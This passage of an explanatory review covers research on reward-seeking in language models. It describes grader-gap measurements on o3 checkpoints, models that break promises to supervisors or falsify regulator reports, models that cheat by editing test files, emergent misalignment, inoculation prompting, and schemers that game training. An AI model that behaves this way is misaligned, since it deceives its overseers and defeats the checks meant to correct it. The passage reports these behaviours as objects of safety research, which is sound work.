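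Let *f* be a feature of the model's output, such as the use of comprehensions, and let ¬*f* be its opposite. *R*(*G_f*, *D*_¬*f*) is how often *f* appears when the model believes that the grader *G* prefers *f* and a rival authority *D* prefers ¬*f*. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

$$\text{rate gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the rival.

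Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers mainly compare log-odds. If *p* is the first rate in the formula above and *q* is the second, the log-odds gap is

$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5. The log-odds of a rate of exactly 0 or 1 are infinite, so the researchers estimate the rate of a feature seen *k* times in *n* programs as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

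Højmark and colleagues do not use the gap to sort models into Carlsmith's classes. But the definitions of those classes imply what an idealised member of each would do if it remembered and believed the documents:

| Model | Believes the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| Model that tries to serve users | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
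| Saint that values passing tests | Its usual style | Its usual style | Zero |
| Misgeneralised model that values short code | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Zero |

A model that writes comprehensions out of habit would also have a gap of zero, so the gap can separate reward-seekers from the other two classes but not saints from misgeneralised models.

### A promise to a supervisor

The clearest result concerns honesty. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, a model needs a particular tool to finish a programming task, but can only get access by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break its promise and finish the task.

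Højmark and colleagues gave this test to the early and late o3 checkpoints, neither of which had received safety training. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
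|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 4.2 |

The log-odds gaps are arithmetic from the published percentages, without the small correction for extreme rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{late}}=\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx 1.90+2.31\approx 4.2$$

$$\Delta_{\text{early}}=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.24}{0.76}\approx -0.405+1.153\approx 0.75$$

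The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, by a factor of about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one.

No single fixed goal explains the late checkpoint's results. A saint whose only goal was for its code to pass the tests would have broken the promise under both beliefs, and a model firmly committed to honesty would have kept it either way. A model that obeyed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern to the late checkpoint's. The early checkpoint behaved more like a model with fixed tendencies, or a mixture of them, that takes some account of the grader.

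The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before any of this finetuning. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behaviour very little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. One would expect this from a reward-seeker that already assumed graders reward completed tasks.

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often than the checkpoint had before the finetuning. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. That makes each copy's rate hard to interpret on its own, but it should affect the gap between the two rates less, since both copies were trained on text about honesty.

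In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that such an answer would fail the grader's unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway.

A second test, Log Falsification, produced the same pattern. In this test, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Changing what the model believed about the grader had little effect on how often the early checkpoint falsified reports, but a large effect on the late checkpoint.

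### Quotation marks, loops and fourteen kinds of task

Honesty is a difficult subject for a broad measurement, because a model may have its own reasons to be honest or dishonest. Højmark and colleagues therefore took most of their measurements on three choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program is correct:

- list comprehensions or for-loops;
- single or double quotation marks;
- code that catches errors and carries on, or code that stops when something goes wrong.

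The researchers used four authorities: an OpenAI grader, the worldwide community of people who program with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. They expected EU law to matter least and included it as a control. Four authorities form six pairs, so with three style choices and two opposite assignments of preferences, they ran 36 separate finetunes for each checkpoint. They used four checkpoints from the same o3 training run and tested the finetuned models on 14 kinds of coding task.

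Four of the 14 were the main coding tests, including Broken Promises Coding. The other ten set a programming task within an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor. In these ten, the researchers scored only code style, not the model's decision. They included them because they thought ambiguous situations would make models think more about grading.

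Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If the model had merely become more responsive to any authority it read about, the gap would have risen similarly in every pairing.

The rise was much less certain in some tasks than in others. The table gives the researchers' estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

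| Test | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Ethical-Dilemma Coding, which combines a moral question with a programming task, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The result was unclear in Agentic Coding, which uses ordinary programming exercises. In the ten added tasks, 20 of the 30 pairings with the grader had a probability above 0.95. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the rise was weaker in some tasks. Those tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often during them.

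These probabilities measure confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. The average for users against EU law also had a 0.98 probability of having risen, although the change was small. The calculation accounts for the limited number of programs in each test, but not for how much the results might vary if the researchers repeated the finetuning.

They did repeat one setting five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with an earlier version of the recipe. The final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their contents, so fully independent sets might have produced more variation.

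### Models with known motives

o3's goals aren't known in advance, so its results can't show whether the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore built three test models from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each one, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve one authority (the grader, users or the leadership) and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing this authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the edited runs.

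Contrastive finetuning mostly identified the authority each model had learned to please. On Short Python Tasks, a set of 100 brief programming requests, every model favoured that authority. For example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users.

The user-pleasing model was the exception. It favoured users on Short Python Tasks but leaned slightly towards the grader in the other three main tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and earlier versions of the test models often relied on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks company policy above users' requests. The user-pleasing model had also learned its role least well. Asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader-pleasing model named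 the grader 99% of the time.

In all four tests, the user-pleasing model was closer to users than the original model, so the method detected the effect of training. But in three of the tests, someone who looked only at the user-pleasing model's gap might have mistaken it for a mild reward-seeker. Comparing the gaps of two versions of a model therefore gives better evidence than measuring the gap of one version alone.

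Two other models gave the method a more independent test. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where only the unit tests determined the reward, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training. They measured the gap in the use of comprehensions on Short Python Tasks, averaged over the three rivals to the grader:

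| Model | Before training to reward hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned more openly about reward, which fits its larger increase. The gaps in the other main tests were also generally larger after the training. The clearest exception was Kimi K2.5 on Broken Promises Coding, partly because it almost never wrote error-catching code there, so the estimates were very imprecise.

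This result bears on whether the models had learned a habit or a goal. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change its loops when its beliefs about the grader changed. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest the training produced a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Højmark and colleagues propose watching for a sudden rise in the gap during training as an early warning of reward hacking, but they haven't tested this.

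### Could something else produce the gap?

The contrast prevents belief transfer only if the model remembers both preferences. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned a planted preference in their reasoning, it was almost always the grader's rather than the rival's. A model that wanted to serve users but remembered only the grader's preference for comprehensions might still assume that users shared it.

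Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled the documents in its written reasoning. The average gap still rose in all three pairings with the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997. But a run qualified if the model recalled just one of the two preferences correctly, so this check doesn't rule out belief transfer. The filter also left very little data, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs in each of the ten added tasks.

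Selective memory may reflect what a model cares about. After training on documents giving EU law and OpenAI's leadership opposing preferences, the leadership-pleasing model recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time. In some of its wrong answers, it first stated both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's. When the researchers trained it on the same EU documents without the opposing ones, it recalled EU law's preference every time. If o3 is similar, it focuses on the grader's preference because of its priorities. But a model can attend closely to a grader without valuing its approval, so this argument supports the researchers' interpretation, though it doesn't prove it.

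Later checkpoints also reason for longer, which gives them more chances to remember the documents. The researchers compared runs with reasoning of similar length and still found a larger gap at the late checkpoint. The rise remained when they measured it in plain rates instead of log-odds.

Alternatively, o3 may find some documents more believable than others. One reader of the study pointed out that a grader might well check for quotation marks, but it would be odd for a company's leadership to care about them. More training on code could make this difference seem greater. Højmark and colleagues asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no sign that the grader's documents had gained relative to the others. The researchers consider this weak evidence because a model's stated rating may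 not reflect how firmly it holds a belief.

A model might also treat the grader as an expert on good code. A saint that valued well-written programs could then follow the grader's taste without caring about reward. A related possibility is that graders are simply closer to programming than the other authorities. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. They point out that the gap also rose in the tasks with ethical conflicts, which only partly answers the objection because those tasks still measured coding style. The broken promises answer it better, since expertise in programming gives a grader no special authority on whether to keep one's word.

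The finetuning may also change more than the intended belief. In a separate test, the three test models took the action their chosen authority wanted in 67–72% of cases before finetuning on the documents and in 37–46% afterwards, although they still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the finetuned and original models broadly on unrelated tasks, so their conclusions about o3 assume that the finetuning left its other tendencies mostly intact.

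A simpler version of the experiment, which put the conflicting preferences in the prompt, did not reproduce the main result. The late checkpoint did not consistently favour the grader more than the early one, and in some variants the early one favoured it more. This method had identified the right authority in a check where the researchers explicitly told a model whom to please.

They trust the finetuning more because the late checkpoint speculated a lot about what the prompts were testing and was worse at following instructions in general. They also expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and only the finetuning showed that growth, but their expectation isn't evidence that the finetuning is right. The better reason to trust it is that it detected the difference in the models Redwood Research had trained.

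Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but their evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. They also compared only four authorities, so something they didn't measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than the grader does.

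### When the gap is zero

A gap near zero is hard to interpret, even without these complications. The model could be a saint, a misgeneralised model or a collection of habits. It could also be a reward-seeker that didn't believe the documents or failed to recall them at the right moment. On Broken Promises Coding, for example, Kimi K2.5's reasoning mentioned the planted preferences about error handling in only about 1% of runs, and its error handling hardly changed.

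Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. So if they found no gap in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the recipe had failed. Asking the model about the planted belief is only a partial check, because a model can recall the belief when questioned and still not use it in a task.

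If the planted belief has clearly taken hold, it can help to look at how often each copy breaks its promise, as well as at the gap between the copies. The gap is zero whether both copies break their promise 90% of the time or 5% of the time, but at the higher rate they may have a fixed goal of finishing tasks, and at the lower rate a fixed commitment to honesty. Developers would still need to know the specified goal to tell whether such a goal was the one that training rewarded.

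More capable models may also realise that the documents are fake. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 transcripts for signs of this and reviewed the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one case, in which a model trained to reward hack wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search could only detect doubts that a model wrote down.

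When a reader asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to be wary of such documents, one of the researchers agreed that this helps. He thought developers could probably train even current models to be very aware of false facts, and he somewhat expected fake documents to stop working on more capable models. Rewarding models for a small grader gap might therefore teach them to spot the documents without changing their goals.

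Even a large, reliable gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A terminal reward-seeker and a schemer could both have broken the promise 87% of the time. Redwood Research also counts a model that wants to be deployed as a fitness-seeker. Such a model might side with the grader or the company's leadership, depending on which it thinks will choose the next model to deploy.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes a test that varies a model's belief about the grader's power. Researchers could use contrastive finetuning for this test too, teaching one copy of a model that the grader's scores determine how developers will change it, and the other that nobody will ever use the scores for training or deployment. The test would work only if a terminal reward-seeker still regarded the unused scores as its reward.

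## Which of the three training favours, and how mixed the result is

Developers can use tests like these to infer a finished model's goal, but they can also ask which goals training tends to produce. If reinforcement learning nearly always led to reward-seekers, they would need much less evidence to treat a new model as one.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that training generally does not produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is mostly processing rubbish, bins and its arm movements. Pressing the button strengthens the computations that led to the action, so the robot gets better at noticing rubbish and more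 inclined to pick it up. Thoughts about the button grow stronger only if the robot was already having them and they contributed to the action.

If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner doesn't expect it to press the button, because doing so would teach it to keep pressing and to put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away has a reason to avoid that.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for a desire for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a desire for red objects as much as a desire for reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume the agent explores far more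 than any real system would.

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, and he expected intelligent agents to want reward only weakly, alongside other things. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining. A language model's pretraining data includes text about graders and rewards, so the model can think about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and training on human ratings may well reinforce those thoughts.

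Carlsmith agrees that reward need not become the model's goal, but he still thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward. This is because such goals lead to high reward, especially in a model that understands its situation. Developers can also find and penalise a goal that doesn't always earn reward, such as collecting any gold object, as long as the model is not gaming its training.

Turner's argument shows that we can't infer that a model wants reward just because developers trained it with rewards, but it doesn't show that the desire is rare. His assumption that models start without thoughts about reward is doubtful for language models, as he now accepts. Carlsmith's reply counts against misgeneralised models, provided that developers think of the right situations in time. But it gives reward-seekers no general advantage over training saints, which also score well wherever nobody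 tampers with the reward process. Reward-seekers would have an advantage if tampering earned extra reward during training, or if the criteria kept changing, as when silver coins replaced gold ones.

### The motive that starts ahead

Redwood Research describes three families of motives that can all earn close to the maximum reward: fitness-seeking, scheming, and a jumble of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. So something other than reward determines which of them emerges, if any.

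One possibility is that it depends on how common each motive was when reinforcement learning began. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of several ways of behaving:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response and π_i is one way of behaving. The weight *w_i* is the probability that the model behaves in that way, and training adjusts the weights through the numbers η_i. If π_i earns *r_i* on average and the whole mixture earns *R̄*, gradient ascent on the reward gives

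$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

A way of behaving therefore grows faster if it earns more than average and if the model already uses it often. Now suppose that two of them both earn the highest available reward, *r**. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar R)$$

As long as some attempts still earn less than *r**, the right-hand side is positive whenever *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂. When two motives are equally rewarded, the gap between the more common one and the other therefore keeps growing.

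Suppose that a coding model fails in 80% of its attempts, succeeds as a saint would in 12%, and succeeds through reward-seeking in 8%. Both kinds of success earn the same reward. Once training has reduced failures to 1%, the equations give the saint a share of about 89% and the reward-seeker about 10%. Swapping their starting shares would swap their final shares, but the developers would see exactly the same rise in the score.

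Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this with three simulated runs that started from different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives. Their training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside the training distribution. Chance also matters, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. If a model happens to act on one motive more often in the first few steps, that motive can gain a lasting lead. Small batches and large updates make this more likely.

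Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They finetuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with roughly equal probability. Each question had a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. On the same set of questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B.

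The training had selected a character without removing the ability to answer. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models, and also when one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. But the researchers had built both characters into the model, so the result shows what can happen to such a mixture, not that ordinary models consist of separate characters with separate motives.

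### What could give a motive its advantage

Besides the starting mixture, how widely a motive applies could also break the tie. A model can try to score well in every training environment, so training has many chances to reinforce that aim, while a trick for skipping slow tests gets reinforced only where there are slow tests. Redwood Research counts this in favour of both reward-seekers and schemers over jumbles of narrow motives.

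The effect of breadth on saints is less clear. The specified goal might be collecting coins in one environment and passing tests in another, so a saint would need either a separate goal for each environment or one general goal that covers them all. "Follow the instructions" is one such general goal, and it applies nearly as widely as "score well". But if training also rewards behaviour that violates the instructions, a saint with this goal will sometimes miss out on reward.

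A motive may also need reasoning that training never uses. According to Redwood Research, this makes schemers less likely. Training might remove their unused reasons for seeking reward and leave only the reward-seeking, much as it might turn a schemer into an influence-seeker.

A similar argument can count against reward-seekers. Working out what a grader will reward takes effort, and in many tasks the instructions already make the right action obvious. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post that models how reward-seeking might emerge, assumes that reward-seeking always helps in training, provided the model is intelligent enough, can infer what earns reward and isn't penalised for reasoning at length. One reader added that skills take a lot of training to learn. If a reward-seeker needed skill at predicting the grader on top of all the ordinary skills for a task, training might improve the ordinary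 skills and never develop the additional one.

A model's motive can also affect how quickly it learns to earn reward. A model that thinks explicitly about its score may try more ways of raising it and apply what it learns in one environment to the next, so poor early attempts might not put it at a lasting disadvantage. But another reader of *Physics of RL* thought it quite plausible that narrower drives make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. For example, a model that likes short code might find a good short program sooner than one that is thinking about how a grader will judge its code.

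If a model comes to value short code before it knows that it is in training, developers can still expose and correct that goal fairly easily. If the goal extends beyond the episode and survives until the model understands training, the model might begin to game its training to protect the goal. Carlsmith thinks this is the most common account of how schemers arise.

If awareness comes first, however, thoughts about reward can compete with other motives from the start. This order seems at least partly realistic for language models, since they learn a lot about AI training during pretraining. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a study of the o3 checkpoints, concludes that models from roughly late 2024 were already better at finding training-gaming strategies than its author had expected by the time their alignment training began. Training a model against its wrong goals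 may therefore come too late to stop it from learning to game the training.

Finally, training may leave a motive in place even though another would earn more reward. Carlsmith calls this slack. With little slack, even a small difference in reward should eventually decide between two motives.

Geodesic gives an example in which honest work solves 80% of tasks and hacking solves all of them, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. If the model starts out equally likely to do either, training teaches it to hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model first becomes honest because it so seldom tries hacking, but continued training eventually turns it into a hacker. To end up with an honest model, a developer would have to stop early and forgo the last 20% of the reward.

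### A model of reward-seeking across many environments

*Physics of RL* combines several of these tie-breakers. It uses "reward-seeking" in the broad sense, for habitual reasoning about reward that guides a model's actions. Every attempt at a task counts as either reward-seeking or not reward-seeking. In environment *e*, the average reward is then

$$R_e=p_e s_e+(1-p_e)l_e$$

The share of attempts that are reward-seeking is *p_e*. Those attempts earn *s_e* on average, and the others earn *l_e*. The post calls *l_e* the local skill because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not help in another.

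All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and can change during training. Let *z_e*, *x_e* and *y_e* be the log-odds of *p_e*, *s_e* and *l_e*. The post's assumptions correspond to equations of this form:

$$\frac{dz_e}{dt}=\sum_f C^z_{ef}\,p_f(1-p_f)(s_f-l_f)$$

$$\frac{dx_e}{dt}=\alpha_s\sum_f C^s_{ef}\,p_f\,s_f(1-s_f)$$

$$\frac{dy_e}{dt}=\alpha_l\sum_f C^l_{ef}\,(1-p_f)\,l_f(1-l_f)$$

In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more reward than the local habits. In the other two, each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. Each *C_ef* measures how much of a change in environment *f* carries over to environment *e*, and equals 1 when the two are the same. The constants α_s and α_l set how quickly the two skills improve, relative to how quickly reward-seeking can spread.

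With a single environment, reward-seeking often loses even if it earns more reward at first. Suppose it earns 0.6 and the local habits earn 0.3, but the model seeks reward in only one attempt in a thousand. If both constants are 1, the log-odds of reward-seeking grow at about 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, while the log-odds of local success grow at about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, 700 times as fast. The local habits are likely to catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still win if the local habits improve slowly enough, or if the skill of seeking reward improves quickly enough to make up for a poor start.

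Now suppose there are *N* identical environments, and that a change in reward-seeking in one carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength, while local habits don't carry over. Reward-seeking then grows 1 + 0.1(*N* − 1) times as fast, and local skill grows at the same rate as before. The table shows how many environments it would take for the two to start out growing equally fast.

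| Reward-seeking attempts at the start | Advantage of local skill in one environment | Environments needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 times as fast | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 70 times as fast | 691 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 times as fast | 6,991 |

An equal start doesn't guarantee that reward-seeking will win, but the table shows why a greater variety of environments can make up for its initial rarity. If reward-seeking is ten times rarer, it takes roughly ten times as many environments to compensate. *Physics of RL* found a similar relationship. On a log-log graph, the number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate by the end of training forms an almost straight line against its initial share.

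The post then simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another, with more learning carrying over between similar ones. The pattern remained as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills. This suggests that the variety that exposes proxy goals might also make reward-seeking more likely.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The equations treat reward-seeking as all or nothing and add up the effects of different environments. They also assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the model when it is seeking reward. *Physics of RL* calls this last assumption unrealistic and says that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely to win. One reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between environments too, yet has nothing to do with reward. The equations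 would apply equally well to a general desire to follow instructions if it had the same advantages. They describe how a broadly useful motive can spread, but it is a further assumption that reward-seeking is that motive.

Nobody has yet fitted the model to a real training run. The increase in grader-following that Højmark and colleagues found during o3's training is consistent with it, but the same increase would be expected if reward-seeking had simply started out ahead. *Physics of RL* proposes training language models to have a known advantage from reward-seeking. Researchers could then run reinforcement learning on single environments and on groups of them to test whether greater variety allows a rarer motive to win.

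### What else training strengthens when it rewards hacking

The equations above include only the reward a motive earns, but motives may also be linked in ways that have nothing to do with reward. One possible example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed this process through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers saved versions of the model at many points in training and used a fixed set of hackable coding problems to measure what the paper calls a learned precursor to reward hacking. They also asked each version a set of questions unrelated to code or graders and recorded how often its answers were misaligned. The coding measure accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment between versions.

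The paper acknowledges that two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated, so it relies more on timing. The precursor appeared about 40 training steps before the hacking and about 45 before the misaligned answers. This makes the precursor a promising warning sign, but doesn't prove that it causes the misalignment, because some third change could produce the precursor first and the misalignment later.

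A misaligned answer to an unrelated question earns no reward, so neither a saint that values passing tests nor a reward-seeker has a reason to give one. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* attributes the link between cheating and such answers to associations that a model learns in pretraining. If the model associates cheating with other bad behaviour, rewarding cheating may strengthen that behaviour too.

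### Asking for the hack

Inoculation prompting is meant to break this association. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits it to Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025). Developers change the training prompt so that it permits or requests the behaviour they expect the model to learn anyway. A model that hard-codes the answers when asked for a correct program is disobeying, and rewarding it may teach it to disobey. If the prompt asks it to exploit the tests, hard-coding the answers follows the instructions. The developers later remove the request and hope that the model stops hacking.

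*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that could cheat at arithmetic puzzles. During training, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that the test would pass perfectly if it did this without errors. Both models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the sentence in the prompt, and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models had tied the behaviour to the prompt and not deeply internalised it.

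Other results are less encouraging. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studies how misalignment spreads from reward hacking. Redwood Research reports that even with inoculation prompting, the models in this study became somewhat misaligned in general and still hacked in use. It also mentions a second study in which models kept hacking after training. Redwood adds that Anthropic probably used inoculation prompting on Claude Opus 4.6, but that the model still hacks when tasks are impossible and sometimes when they are possible.

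Redwood Research suggests that the effect might wear off because paying attention to the request takes some computation, and in training the request always calls for the same behaviour. A model that ignored it and hacked everywhere would get just as much reward. Training could therefore weaken the part of the model that checks for permission, as it could a schemer's unused reasons for seeking reward. Some of the circuits that produce hacks may never have depended on the request, and training would strengthen those too.

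How developers give the permission may also matter. One of the prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists possible hacks, such as ending a program before the tests can run. It asks the model to hack at every opportunity because this helps the developers find weaknesses in their training environments. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that synthetic document finetuning, the method Højmark and colleagues used to plant beliefs, does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, so training on documents apparently can't replace a request in the prompt.

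The results are also easy to misread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a related technique before reinforcement learning starts, and warns that a low rate of misalignment after a fixed number of steps may mean only that the reinforcement learning had not got far. Runs that differed only in their random starting point became misaligned at different times. A fairer comparison would wait until the models hack equally often during training, then test them without the request.

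### Choosing a motive for the hacking

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r)* proposes, as a second line of defence, giving a model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, so that rewarded hacks strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one. The motive is called a "spillway motivation", after the channels that carry excess water safely away from a dam. It is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe, so the developers would in effect be making a reward-seeker on purpose.

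They would then satisfy the desire whenever the model was in use by truthfully promising it the maximum score whatever it did. The earlier coding model scored 10 for hard-coding and 8 for an honest attempt, and cared about honest work as much as about 1 point. In training it hard-codes, because 10 is more than 8 + 1. If it will receive 10 either way, an honest attempt is worth 11 to it, so its mild preference for honest work is enough to make it choose the honest attempt.

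For this to work, the model has to believe the promise, and the desire has to concern the score that the developers announce rather than a number in a database. The model should also ignore rewards from outsiders and from other episodes. Developers might instil all this with synthetic documents, with examples of suitable reasoning or by changing the document that describes how the model should behave. They could also use inoculation prompting, which changes what a hack means in a particular prompt. This proposal instead changes which motives come most readily to the model before training rewards any hacks.

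Redwood Research lists several ways the plan could fail:

- The model might hack out of habit, in which case a guaranteed score would make no difference.
- The desire for a high score might crowd out the better motives that are supposed to take over once it is satisfied.
- The model might use the skills it learned in training only when there was a score to gain, and stop trying hard in use.
- Explaining the plan to the model could make it think more about its training and how to resist it.

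The first problem might be easier to deal with than the others, because developers can more easily notice and correct a fixed habit. The second is more serious, because a model that cared only about its score could behave well in alignment training without adopting the values behind that behaviour. When Redwood Research published the proposal, it was still running its experiments and had no results to report.

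### Models with more than one motive

The spillway plan needs a model that wants a high score and also cares about honest work. Carlsmith considers such mixtures fairly plausible, although he mostly analyses pure cases for simplicity. He expects training to weaken any motive in the mixture that reduces reward, and thinks this could push models towards purer types over time.

The gold coins example shows how a second motive might escape this pressure. Suppose a model values each point of reward at 1 and each gold object at an extra 0.5. In situation (a), it can collect either five coins, worth 5 points of reward, or ten unrewarded gold cupcakes. It values the coins at 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and the cupcakes at 10 × 0.5 = 5, so it takes the coins, as a pure reward-seeker would. It loses no reward, so its behaviour creates no training pressure against its liking for gold. If cupcakes later become twice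 as easy to collect, it can get twenty, which it values at 10, so it takes them instead of the coins.

This model adds the values of reward and gold, so each choice has a definite explanation. Geodesic considers a looser arrangement, "motivational superposition", in which several drives favour the same action and no single one is *the* reason for it. Training would then strengthen every drive that contributed, so one successful program could reinforce both a wish to help and a wish to score well.

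Geodesic speculates that this could make schemers less likely. Suppose a model's good behaviour comes partly from a sincere motive and partly from a scheming one. The scheming motive sometimes pushes towards defecting, so it supports the good behaviour less reliably, and training may gradually give more weight to the sincere motive. This depends on the schemer occasionally defecting where training can penalise it, since a schemer that always waited for a safe opportunity would be at no disadvantage.

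Motives can also vary with context. Barzdukas and colleagues extended their experiment to six kinds of task and built a model that learned to refuse whichever kinds they left out of training. When they trained it on the first, fourth and sixth kinds, it consistently refused the other three. Another model's performance depended on the task's date. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its work on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 did not help with those from 2027.

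This weakens the case for relying on training during everyday use to keep a reward-seeker well behaved. If a model distinguishes sharply between contexts, each round of training may correct its behaviour only in the context it covers. The researchers deliberately built these models to fail, and a real model may not separate its tasks so sharply. But real models do distinguish between tests and ordinary use, so a similar division is possible.

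### From habits to a single goal

Some models may have no overall goal, only a collection of drives that different situations set off. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts this as a real stage in an agent's development but argues that training pushes agents beyond it, towards becoming "wrapper-minds", which put all their abilities to work for one fixed goal. Each training update corrects a mistake, so the essay reasons that training tends towards minds that would not have made the mistake. An agent that pursues the right single goal everywhere would need no further correction. The essay allows that the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans.

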